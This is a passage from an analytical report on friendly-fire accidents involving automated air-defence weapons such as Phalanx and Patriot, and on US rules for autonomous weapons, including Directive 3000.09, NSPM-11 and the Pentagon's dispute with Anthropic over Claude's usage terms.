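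The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the friendly fire later, in the afternoon, after *Gloucester* had left. Another British destroyer, HMS *Exeter*, saw smoke on the shore and warned of a probable missile, but the smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. *Missouri* released chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar, and the chaff drifted between the two American ships. *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, already in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired. Some of the rounds hit *Missouri*, but nobody died.

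The War Zone's version is more detailed, and it makes the failure worse because there was no missile. A false alarm led *Missouri*'s crew to release chaff as a decoy, and the chaff became a false target for *Jarrett*'s gun. After that morning's attack, it was reasonable for *Jarrett*'s crew to keep the gun ready and for *Missouri*'s to release chaff. A test for speed should have rejected a cloud drifting on the wind, but evidently it did not. An operator might have stopped the gun if he had heard in time that *Missouri* was firing chaff.

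On 4 June 1996, during RIMPAC, a large naval exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6E attack aircraft that was towing a target for gunnery practice. Both crew members survived, as The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* recounts. The gun was suspected at first, but investigators later blamed human error, because an officer had given the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within range.

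*Yugiri*'s gun could not correct that mistake. The aircraft and the target were flying one behind the other on the same course at the same speed, so any test that accepted the target would also accept the aircraft. The aircrew were protected only if an officer waited to fire until they were clear.

Two of these three accidents happened in exercises. No missile was coming, so the crews did not need the speed that justifies an automatic gun in battle and could have taken as long as they liked to check the area.

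### USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired a shot. Iraq, then at war with Iran, apologised for the attack, and the US government treated it as a mistake.

Three days after the attack, Brindel told reporters that Phalanx was being switched from manual to automatic when the first missile hit. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal investigation, released by the U.S. Navy (2018) with many passages removed, found that the gun was in standby throughout, not even in manual. Brindel also said he was in the command centre at the time, but Sharp found that he was in his cabin until the first missile struck. Sharp's version is more reliable because his team questioned the crew and reconstructed events from radio recordings.

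The investigation shows how many earlier chances the crew had:

- **20:50** The sailor who operated Phalanx left for the toilet. A senior technician had given permission, but neither of the officers in charge of the watch knew.
- **21:02** The tactical action officer learned that the Mirage would pass within about four nautical miles.
- **21:03** A sailor asked to send the aircraft a standard radio warning. The officer replied, "No, wait."
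- **21:05** The Mirage turned toward the ship, 32.5 nautical miles away. Nobody in the combat information centre noticed for about two minutes.
- **21:07** The aircraft fired its first missile. A lookout saw the light, but at first the crew took it for something on the surface of the sea.
- **21:09** The lookout called out an incoming missile. His warning reached the bridge but not the tactical action officer. The first Exocet hit, and the second followed 20 to 30 seconds later.

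The Phalanx operator was still away. Shipmates had sent someone to find him at 21:04.

The timing suggests that automatic mode might have saved the ship. The Los Angeles Times gives the Exocet's speed as 600 miles an hour, or about 270 metres a second, so each missile would have been within the gun's reach for about 13 seconds. The missiles arrived at least 20 seconds apart, which would have let Phalanx finish firing at the first before the second came into range.

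The missiles' direction is a bigger problem. They came in about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, and the frigate's only Phalanx stood near the stern, where the ship's structure blocked its view forward. A 1988 analysis by the U.S. Naval Institute, an American association for naval professionals, places the missiles near the edge of the gun's firing arc and possibly along its blind zone. The crew would probably have had to turn the ship as well as set the switch, but *Stark* held its course.

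The gun also had a known fault. It had intermittently failed a test because of a badly connected wire. The captain knew but did not formally report it, because his combat systems officer had told him that the gun would still work in a special battle setting. The crew had not fired Phalanx since 22 March, although the maintenance schedule called for regular calibration firing. They wrongly believed they could fire it only in areas approved for gunnery. The Naval Institute found no evidence that the gun was out of action, but after eight weeks without firing it may have had faults nobody had found.

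Automatic mode would therefore have given *Stark* a chance of stopping the missiles, but a good chance only if someone had also turned the ship. Someone had to recognise the danger before taking either step.

### Why nobody switched it on

Brindel's reason for avoiding automatic mode was generally sound. According to the Naval Institute, Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day and had made 330 attack flights in nine months, all aimed at other ships. Brindel said the rules in force treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly. Shooting one down could have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

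That reason was weak that evening, however. The crew expected the Mirage to pass about four nautical miles (7.4 km) away, twice the distance at which Phalanx opens fire, so the gun could not have hit it on that course. To come within reach, the aircraft would have had to leave its expected path and fly almost straight at the ship, which is when the crew would have wanted the gun ready. Automatic mode would therefore have added almost no risk to the Iraqi pilot, though it could have endangered another friendly aircraft if one was much nearer.

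The destroyer USS *Coontz* had handled a similar approach better three days earlier. According to the Naval Institute, *Coontz* asked an Iraqi Mirage to identify itself when it came within 39 miles. While waiting for an answer, the crew turned the ship so that its weapons could aim at the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The Mirage never turned toward the ship. These steps harmed no one and could be undone in a minute.

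The Naval Institute thinks *Stark*'s tactical action officer should have put Phalanx on automatic once the Mirage turned, four minutes before the first hit. That was enough time to switch modes, but he did not see the turn until two minutes later, and even then the gun stayed in standby. A mode that fires in seconds is useless if the crew has to turn it on and has not noticed the attack. The Navy reprimanded Brindel and the weapons officer, and both were to leave the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

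*Gravely*'s crew had a much easier judgement to make in 2024, because the Houthis had been firing at ships for more than two months and the crew knew a missile might come. The officials who described the interception did not say whether Phalanx was in automatic, or why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile sooner. With the missile a mile away, an operator in manual could just have fired in time if he was already watching. A gun in standby with nobody at the panel, as on *Stark*, would almost certainly have fired too late.

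### When to switch, and when to switch back

The three accidental shootings killed one person, while 37 people died on *Stark*, where the gun did not fire. These counts are not enough to compare the risk of leaving the gun on with the risk of leaving it off, because nobody has published how many hours ships spend in each mode and a single Exocet attack caused 37 of the 38 deaths. The *Yugiri* shooting could also have killed two people, and if the gun had hit a helicopter full of troops instead, as many people might have died as on *Stark*.

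The cases support a rule that ties the gun's setting to events a crew can observe. The rule could require the gun to be in manual, with an operator at the panel, once an armed aircraft is close enough to hit the ship with its missiles. The Exocet's nominal range was 38 nautical miles, so on *Stark* this would have applied before the Mirage turned. If the aircraft then turned toward the ship or locked its radar on it, the rule could require automatic unless a friendly aircraft was within about 10 km. The officer would have had to notice only where the aircraft was and what it was doing, although *Stark*'s crew missed even that for two minutes. He would not have had to decide that a country he regarded as almost an ally was attacking him.

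A rule for switching off automatic mode matters just as much, and is easier to neglect because nothing prompts the crew to make that decision. *Jarrett*'s gun was still in automatic in the afternoon, with a battleship nearby that was likely to release chaff. The crew could not simply have declared the danger over, since another Silkworm might have come. Switching to manual with an alert operator would have been a reasonable compromise against a subsonic missile, because about 18 seconds pass between the system ranking the missile and the gun opening fire. Against a missile at 900 metres a second, that interval is six seconds, which makes the compromise largely unworkable.

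Phalanx's short range makes its automatic mode easier to use safely, because the crew mainly has to know which friendly ships and aircraft are within a few kilometres, and can often see them. The crew of a battery whose missiles fly tens of kilometres has to know the same about a far larger volume of sky, most of which they cannot see.

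## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

A Patriot crew cannot see most of the airspace its battery fires into, and friendly aircraft use that airspace too. In the first two weeks of the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriots shot down a British Tornado bomber and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, killing three airmen. A soldier approved the shot at the Tornado. Some Patriot units then took a precaution so that someone would double-check before launching a missile. It failed ten days after the Tornado was shot down, when a battery fired automatically at the F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

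### A mode designed for nuclear war

Two soldiers sit in the truck that controls a Patriot battery. The computers classify each track as an aircraft or a type of missile, and according to MIT Technology Review they can also work out where a missile will land. The soldiers see the results as icons on a screen. In semi-automatic mode they must approve each shot, and in automatic mode the system fires unless they stop it.

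Hawley began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and once asked an engineer at the main contractor where the rules for automatic mode had come from. The engineer said they came from Safeguard, a missile-defence system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once somebody gave Safeguard permission to engage, its computer controlled the battle. Its targets were nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where no friendly pilot flies, and in a nuclear war its commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot had to operate much lower, where friendly and enemy aircraft mix.

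Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal setting. Early studies that Hawley worked on found reasons against this. The mode's rules were "brittle", meaning that they worked badly in unusual or ambiguous situations, and operators had few points at which they could influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it was already available and might help in some Cold War emergency.

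From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds, because these engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to direct step by step. There were stories of near misses on friendly aircraft, but no shootdown. Hawley thinks the Army came home complacent. His 1992 paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence had no effect, and the Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded in a briefing after the 2003 war that Patriot's control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. The Army said some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

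The original objection to automatic mode concerned aircraft, and nobody had answered it. The Army had a good reason to switch the mode on to defend against ballistic missiles, but friendly aircraft were still flying in the same airspace.

### Warnings before the war

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed how Patriot performed in Iraq. The coalition deployed up to 40 American fire units, each roughly one battery, and 22 from four other countries. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but they had no assigned role against aircraft.

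In both shootdowns, the Patriot crews believed they were firing at a missile because their screens labelled the plane as one. Theodore Postol, a physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, told the Los Angeles Times that with Iraq's air force grounded there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane", but a rule against firing at aircraft would not have prevented either shootdown, given what the crews believed.

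There had been signs that the labels were unreliable. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for a Dallas television station, describes what the station's team saw while living with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion. Missiles appeared on the screens when nobody had launched any. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the contractor, threw open the door of the operations centre and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. A Patriot unit in Jordan had already had trouble with false tracks, but the Army later admitted in an internal report that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

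Pilots were nervous too. More than 1,000 aircraft flew over Iraq every day, according to UPI (2003), and in his last e-mail home, Lieutenant Nathan White, an F/A-18 pilot, listed American Patriots among his main worries.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun descending toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. With about one minute to decide, they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at nearly 18,000 feet (about 5,500 metres) and killed both men on board.

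This account comes from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an inquiry that had the flight recorder, the wreckage and witnesses from both countries. The inquiry found that much had gone wrong before the crew's minute began:

- **Classification.** The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile drew on types from all over the world, so it was very broad. A Tornado starting its descent fitted it. A description based on what Iraq actually had would have been much narrower.
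- **The aircraft's IFF.** Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode before the engines started, and it worked. The inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The likeliest cause was a power failure of a kind that set off no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but the airmen had to know that theirs had failed.
- **The battery's IFF.** The battery had never loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely, though the codes would not have helped if the power failure had silenced both modes.
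- **Communications.** The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they saw little of the wider air picture.
- **Routes.** Whoever planned the return procedures had not taken the Patriot positions into account.

The crew could still have saved the Tornado by waiting, because the computer would probably have reclassified it when its path changed. But the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also had permission to fire in self-defence. The US military's inquiry, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent.

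According to Scharre, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so it fired only after a person approved the launch. He had little to go on except the symbol and the missing IFF reply, both of which the computer also had.

### A safeguard that became a trigger

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy missile site and destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Another pilot, quoted in *Machine Failing*, said that Patriots had been locking on to their aircraft regularly.

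After the Tornado shootdown, some Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. This kept the computer's fast reactions, and commanders thought it would also give them time for a second look before they made the launchers ready.

This safeguard worked only while the launchers stayed on standby. In semi-automatic mode, someone must still approve the shot after the launchers are ordered ready. In automatic mode, no further approval is needed, so the same order permits the system to fire at whatever the computer has already classified as a threat. The order's wording did not make clear whether it was only a preparation or permission to fire.

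Just after midnight on 2 April, White was finishing a bombing mission near Karbala, where Army intelligence expected Iraq to use missiles with chemical warheads. The following sequence combines Hawley's account with what unnamed Army sources told Riggs:

1. Interference between radars produced the track of a ballistic missile. There was no missile.
2. The track looked convincing at Echo Battery, the unit nearest to it. The symbol indicated that several batteries were following the object, and the computer showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo itself.
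3. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for a shot and had not yet decided to take one.
4. Echo was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The tactical director did not know this or had forgotten it. When the launchers became ready, the system fired two missiles.
5. An interceptor reached the area and turned on its own seeker. It found no ballistic missile there, but it found White's F/A-18.

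An operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles were launched before anyone checked.

The fifth step is Hawley's reconstruction, and Scharre says investigators never established why the interceptor steered toward the jet. Riggs's sources thought the missile symbol on the screen represented the F/A-18 itself. The two accounts may overlap, because White's jet may have caused the false track that led the missile toward him. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* that such tracks could arise when neighbouring Patriot radars followed the same aircraft. This is hard to settle because the battalion's data recorders were all broken. The official investigation took more than 20 months to come out. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that it attributed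 the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had enough evidence to abort the missiles in flight and could have done so. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight. Failing to abort was also a smaller mistake than the launch itself. The battalion had fired a missile that its director had not meant to fire, and a reprimand would not prevent the same thing from happening to another director.

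White's flight leader nearly died as well. About 100 miles to the south, the crew of Alpha Battery saw the symbol for his F/A-18 change from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, but they were farther back and had more time, so officers held off while they examined the flight data. The next day Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while its link to headquarters was down. Its officers had authority to fire in that situation but held fire because they no longer trusted the screen. The operator who shot down PS752 over Tehran in 2020 had also lost contact with his superiors, but he fired because he still trusted his screen.

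### Two in eleven, or three in twelve?

Published accounts give different figures for how often Patriot engaged the wrong target. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) gives the clearest count. American units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their 11 targets were friendly. Hawley's later *Patriot Wars* describes the same figure as two out of 11 "ballistic missile engagements". That wording is wrong, or at least loose, because the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

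*Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent. One of the three is the F-16 incident, in which the aircraft fired the only missile. Three is the right count of clashes between Patriots and friendly aircraft, but Patriot fired at friendly aircraft in two of 11 engagements.

Neither count includes the near misses that Riggs describes or six Iraqi missiles that crews did not fire at because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful.

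### Why a small error rate was not small enough

Patriot was accurate, yet it aimed nearly a fifth of its shots at friendly aircraft, mostly because there were so many of them. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days that the Defense Science Board studied, compared with nine enemy ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

Suppose, for example, that a system detects 2,000 friendly tracks and 20 hostile ones. It correctly classifies 98 per cent of the hostile tracks and mistakes 0.5 per cent of the friendly ones for threats. On average, it will fire at 19.6 hostile tracks (0.98 × 20) and 10 friendly ones (0.005 × 2,000), so about one in three of its engagements will be against friends. An operator who knows that the system correctly classifies 99.5 per cent of friendly tracks might not expect that share to be so high.

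The share changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Case | Hostile tracks fired at | Friendly tracks fired at | Share of shots at friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example as it stands | 19.6 | 10 | 34% |
| Half the false-alarm rate | 19.6 | 5 | 20% |
| Ten times as many hostile tracks | 196 | 10 | 5% |
| A person rejects 90% of false alarms and, by mistake, 5% of real threats | 18.6 | 1 | 5% |

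The machine is no better in the third case than in the first, but it faces a heavier attack. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's largely automatic operation made sense for heavy attacks. The same settings were much more dangerous in a war where Iraq fired a missile every few days. The decision to use automatic mode should therefore depend on how many real threats a crew can expect as well as on how fast they fly.

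Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights in 2003, an error rate of about 0.005 per cent, or a hundredth of the 0.5 per cent in the example. The rate per observation was even lower, since the Board thought the units might have seen friendly aircraft millions of times. But there were so few real missiles to shoot at that two of the 11 engagements were still against friendly aircraft.

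The last row of the table shows why a second look is worthwhile, but the 90 per cent is an assumption and depends on where the person gets their information. A person who can ask headquarters, or who has time to watch the track slow down or turn, may well catch most false alarms. If they only look at the same icon and agree with it, they catch none, and the share stays at a third.

### Three explanations

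Scharre treats the shootdowns as "normal accidents", an idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Such a system will almost certainly have an accident if it is used enough, even though any particular accident is unlikely.

The F/A-18 shootdown fits this theory well. Radar interference, a precaution adopted ten days earlier, a mode setting and a missile's seeker combined within seconds in a way that no one had planned for. The Tornado shootdown fits less well, because many of the faults behind it were already known. Exercises had shown that the encrypted IFF mode performed badly, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Tests had also shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, and people who had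 heard from Jordan already knew about the false tracks. Scharre accepts that the IFF failure and the operator's excessive trust were preventable. His theory is a good reason to expect accidents of some kind, but it does not excuse leaving known faults in place.

Hawley puts more weight on trust and training. After the war, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team looked into this, and *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that crews had learned routines by rote and had little practice in judging unusual cases. It also reports that the Army often put inexperienced people in key posts. The Army's own board of inquiry wrote that Patriot was too deadly a weapon to give to crews "trained to such a limited standard".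 Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

The best evidence for Hawley is what happened at Alpha Battery, and at Echo a day later. They had the same equipment and the same kind of false label, but their officers held fire. Echo's officers had not been retrained overnight, but they had a new distrust of the screen, so the episode supports Hawley's view of trust more than his view of training. Alpha also had extra time, and Ding argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer reliably. Hawley partly agrees. He now thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system dependably, which suggests that longer training may not solve the problem.

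Ding's own explanation, in *Machine Failing*, is the way the Army bought the software. As with Aegis, the soldiers who would use Patriot were consulted near the end, when changes were expensive. Hawley told him of an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding also cites the Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. Patriot failed to intercept it because of a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it.

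The use of standby launchers supports Ding's theory more strongly than he seems to notice. Commanders wanted a mode in which the computer handled everything except the final consent to fire at a ballistic missile, which a person would give. Patriot had no such mode, so they improvised one with the launchers' standby setting, which was meant for something else. If designers had tested automatic mode with working crews early on, somebody would probably have asked for that consent step. Ding's theory explains much less well the Tornado's broken IFF, the communications equipment that had not arrived, or the routes. He also concedes that the false tracks would have been hard to discover during development.

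Hawley's and Ding's explanations overlap, since Hawley traces the crews' failings to earlier decisions by designers, testers and trainers, and much of Ding's evidence on Patriot comes from Hawley. They differ mainly about the remedy. For the F/A-18, Ding's remedy is stronger, because a proper consent step would have prevented the launch even with a mediocre crew. In the Tornado case, there was a consent step and the operator gave his consent, so preventing the launch would have required either a more accurate label for the aircraft or a more sceptical operator. Scharre's argument applies to the risk that remains after both remedies, and with 41,000 flights a month even a small risk leads to deaths.

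### What the Army changed

After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get approval. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

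The Army also replaced the improvised standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe. According to the Armed Forces Journal article, it has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, except that operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. An order to ready the launchers can therefore no longer cause them to fire. New procedures increased oversight of firing decisions, and instructors began teaching cases like those of 2003 and showing trainees how to question the computer's classification. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry called for an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

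Experts disagree about whether these corrections were enough. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had fixed the problems behind the shootdowns, in both the system and the training. A year later Hawley, who had spent years working on the corrections, was much less satisfied. Crews still made mistakes like those of 2003 when tests of new Patriot software departed from the script. The Army had not made training substantially longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became really good at this one. In 2011 the Pentagon's chief weapons tester had similarly said that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley's account is more convincing because he had seen the crews at work. The specific problem that led to White's death has probably been fixed, but the conditions that made crews believe a wrong label have only partly changed.

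Patriot's later safety record cannot easily settle the argument. Years without a Patriot shootdown would not be strong evidence for the changes, because as long as the Air Force has to approve every shot, it is hard to tell whether the crews have become better at deciding when to fire. The three F-15Es lost over Kuwait in 2026 are not evidence against the changes, since the reported shooter was a fighter pilot.

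## What may machines do without asking under today's rules?

The Pentagon kept automatic modes after the friendly-fire deaths of 2003. In 2012 it issued its first general policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which let crews go on using such modes to defend bases and ships. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American rule on which weapons may fire without a person approving each shot.

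On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to leave the people who command and operate an autonomous weapon "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition. It does not require a person to approve each shot, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated, and sets out how officials may approve such a weapon. People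 can therefore exercise their judgement earlier, when they decide where and when to switch the weapon on and what it may fire at.

Pentagon officials sometimes describe a stricter rule than the directive sets. One official, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, said the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is wrong in the usual sense of "in the loop". The operator of a Patriot battery in automatic mode is on the loop, and the directive allows this. A member of Congress who relied on the official's statement would wrongly think that the Pentagon had already banned this kind of operation, when it only regulates it.

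The directive also sets more exact requirements. A weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop and request the operator's input. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. Patriot's controls did not make this clear in 2003, when an order to ready the launchers at Echo Battery also released two missiles.

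Other governments use different wording, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several examples. Britain refers to "appropriate human oversight", and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control". That sounds stricter, but it still leaves open whether a person with ten seconds to stop a shot has meaningful control of it.

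### The exemption for defensive weapons

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before the Pentagon develops them and again before it fields them. The main exception is for weapons that defend bases and crewed vessels or vehicles. Its conditions closely match what air-defence crews were already doing:

| Condition for the exemption | Existing practice |
|---|---|
| An operator supervises the weapon and can stop an engagement | Patriot crews can halt or abort a shot, and a sailor can order Phalanx to hold fire |
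| The weapon selects materiel (military equipment) as its targets | The automatic modes are for missiles, aircraft and drones |
| It provides local defence of a base with people on it, or of a crewed platform such as a ship | A battery guards an airfield, or a ship defends itself |
| The attack is "time-critical" or a "saturation" attack | A missile arrives half a minute after it crosses the horizon, or many arrive at once |

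Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx were all in service decades before the Department of Defense issued its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The Pentagon described the automatic weapons it already had and excused others like them from the new review, rather than working out from first principles when a machine should be allowed to fire. The 2012 exemption covered the defence of crewed platforms and staffed bases. The 2023 version added "networked defense", in which the weapon may be away from the base it protects, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.

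The exemption fits Phalanx best because the gun has a short range. It fits Patriot less well, because the Pentagon set no distance for "local" and a battery protecting one airfield can fire at aircraft tens of kilometres away.

The materiel condition also protects fewer people than it seems to. It keeps an exempt weapon from choosing foot soldiers as targets, but a crewed aircraft counts as materiel, as Lieutenant White's F/A-18 would have.

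Supervision has to let the operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An alert operator could do that if a gun were firing at one harmless object after another. But shooting down even one airliner is unacceptable, and when the weapon is defending against a fast missile, the operator may have only a few seconds to notice a mistake. The exemption therefore relies on supervision in fast engagements, where supervision is weakest. This is still reasonable for a ship's crew who would otherwise die, but much less clearly so for an air-defence battery in a quiet week with friendly aircraft overhead.

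Exempt weapons skip the senior review but must still meet the directive's other requirements, including realistic testing, a legal review and a written explanation of why the exemption applies. A commander who wants to use one in some other way, for example to attack, must get specific approval. The directive does not specify which officer may switch on the automatic mode at a given time, which depends on the rules of engagement and, at sea, the captain's battle orders.

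### Small drones

A gun that selects and shoots down drones by itself can qualify for the exemption, since drones are equipment and thirty arriving at once are a saturation attack. A single slow drone is a harder case because, at 50 metres a second, it takes 72 seconds to cross the 3,600 metres within which Phalanx can fire, long enough for a person to look at it and decide whether to shoot.

The Pentagon wants more of these weapons quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a November memo from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, that is meant to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding them. Permission to fire is granted separately. On American soil, a federal law (section 130i of title 10) lets the defence secretary authorise personnel to disable or destroy drones that threaten certain military sites. A base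 commander could therefore have a gun that needed no senior review but still lack permission to use it.

### Weapons that need senior approval

LOCAAS, the flying weapon that searched for missile launchers, would need the full review under today's directive. It did not defend anything, so it would not qualify for the exemption. Its makers could not avoid the review by arguing that an operator had chosen the target in advance. An operator may choose "a particular formation of enemy tanks" and leave the weapon to hit it, but choosing a model of tank, or missile launchers in general, is too broad to count.

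Three officials must approve the weapon before development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it behaves in unintended ways.

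The directive requires a new review if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later change substantially, but it doesn't define "substantially". This could matter a great deal for AI, because developers may retrain a model every few weeks. Reviewing the weapon after every retraining would overwhelm the reviewers, but without any new reviews it may come to behave quite differently from the one they approved.

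It is hard to tell how strict the review is in practice. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or officials had waived it. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", which would presumably be common in a war.

The directive does not cover mines, so CAPTOR, the torpedo-firing mine, would not need the three signatures. It also excludes software that is not part of a weapon system, even if the software recommends targets to someone who then fires. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system. The *Gettysburg* shootdown supports this, because the captain probably approved the shots himself, and the error came earlier, when the jets appeared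 as unknown tracks.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The directive is department policy, so the department can waive or rewrite it. This became important in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025.

Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and the department then ordered Claude's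 removal.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who may rule out firing without human approval. Under the directive, three officials can approve an autonomous weapon after a review. Anthropic's terms would have taken that choice away from them for any weapon that used Claude. The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only outside limit, but no American statute generally forbids weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. If the Pentagon relaxed the directive, an "any lawful use" contract would allow uses that the directive now restricts, and the supplier could not block them.

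Each position has some merit. A navy cannot sensibly depend on a supplier that might withdraw its consent during a war. But a supplier may know better than its customer where its model is unreliable, and the customer's own safeguard was being revised at the time.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal. The Washington court decided the case on procurement law, so its ruling did not settle whether an AI model is reliable enough to fire without approval.

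By then Trump had turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. NSPM-11 tells national security agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or change it materially, without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, unless an agency head grants a waiver. The memorandum, which Nguyen and Horowitz examine in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, places accountability for military AI in the chain of command and not with outside regulators. Officers and officials therefore decide what a machine may do without asking, and a company that objects can at most keep its own product out of military use.

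### What Congress may add

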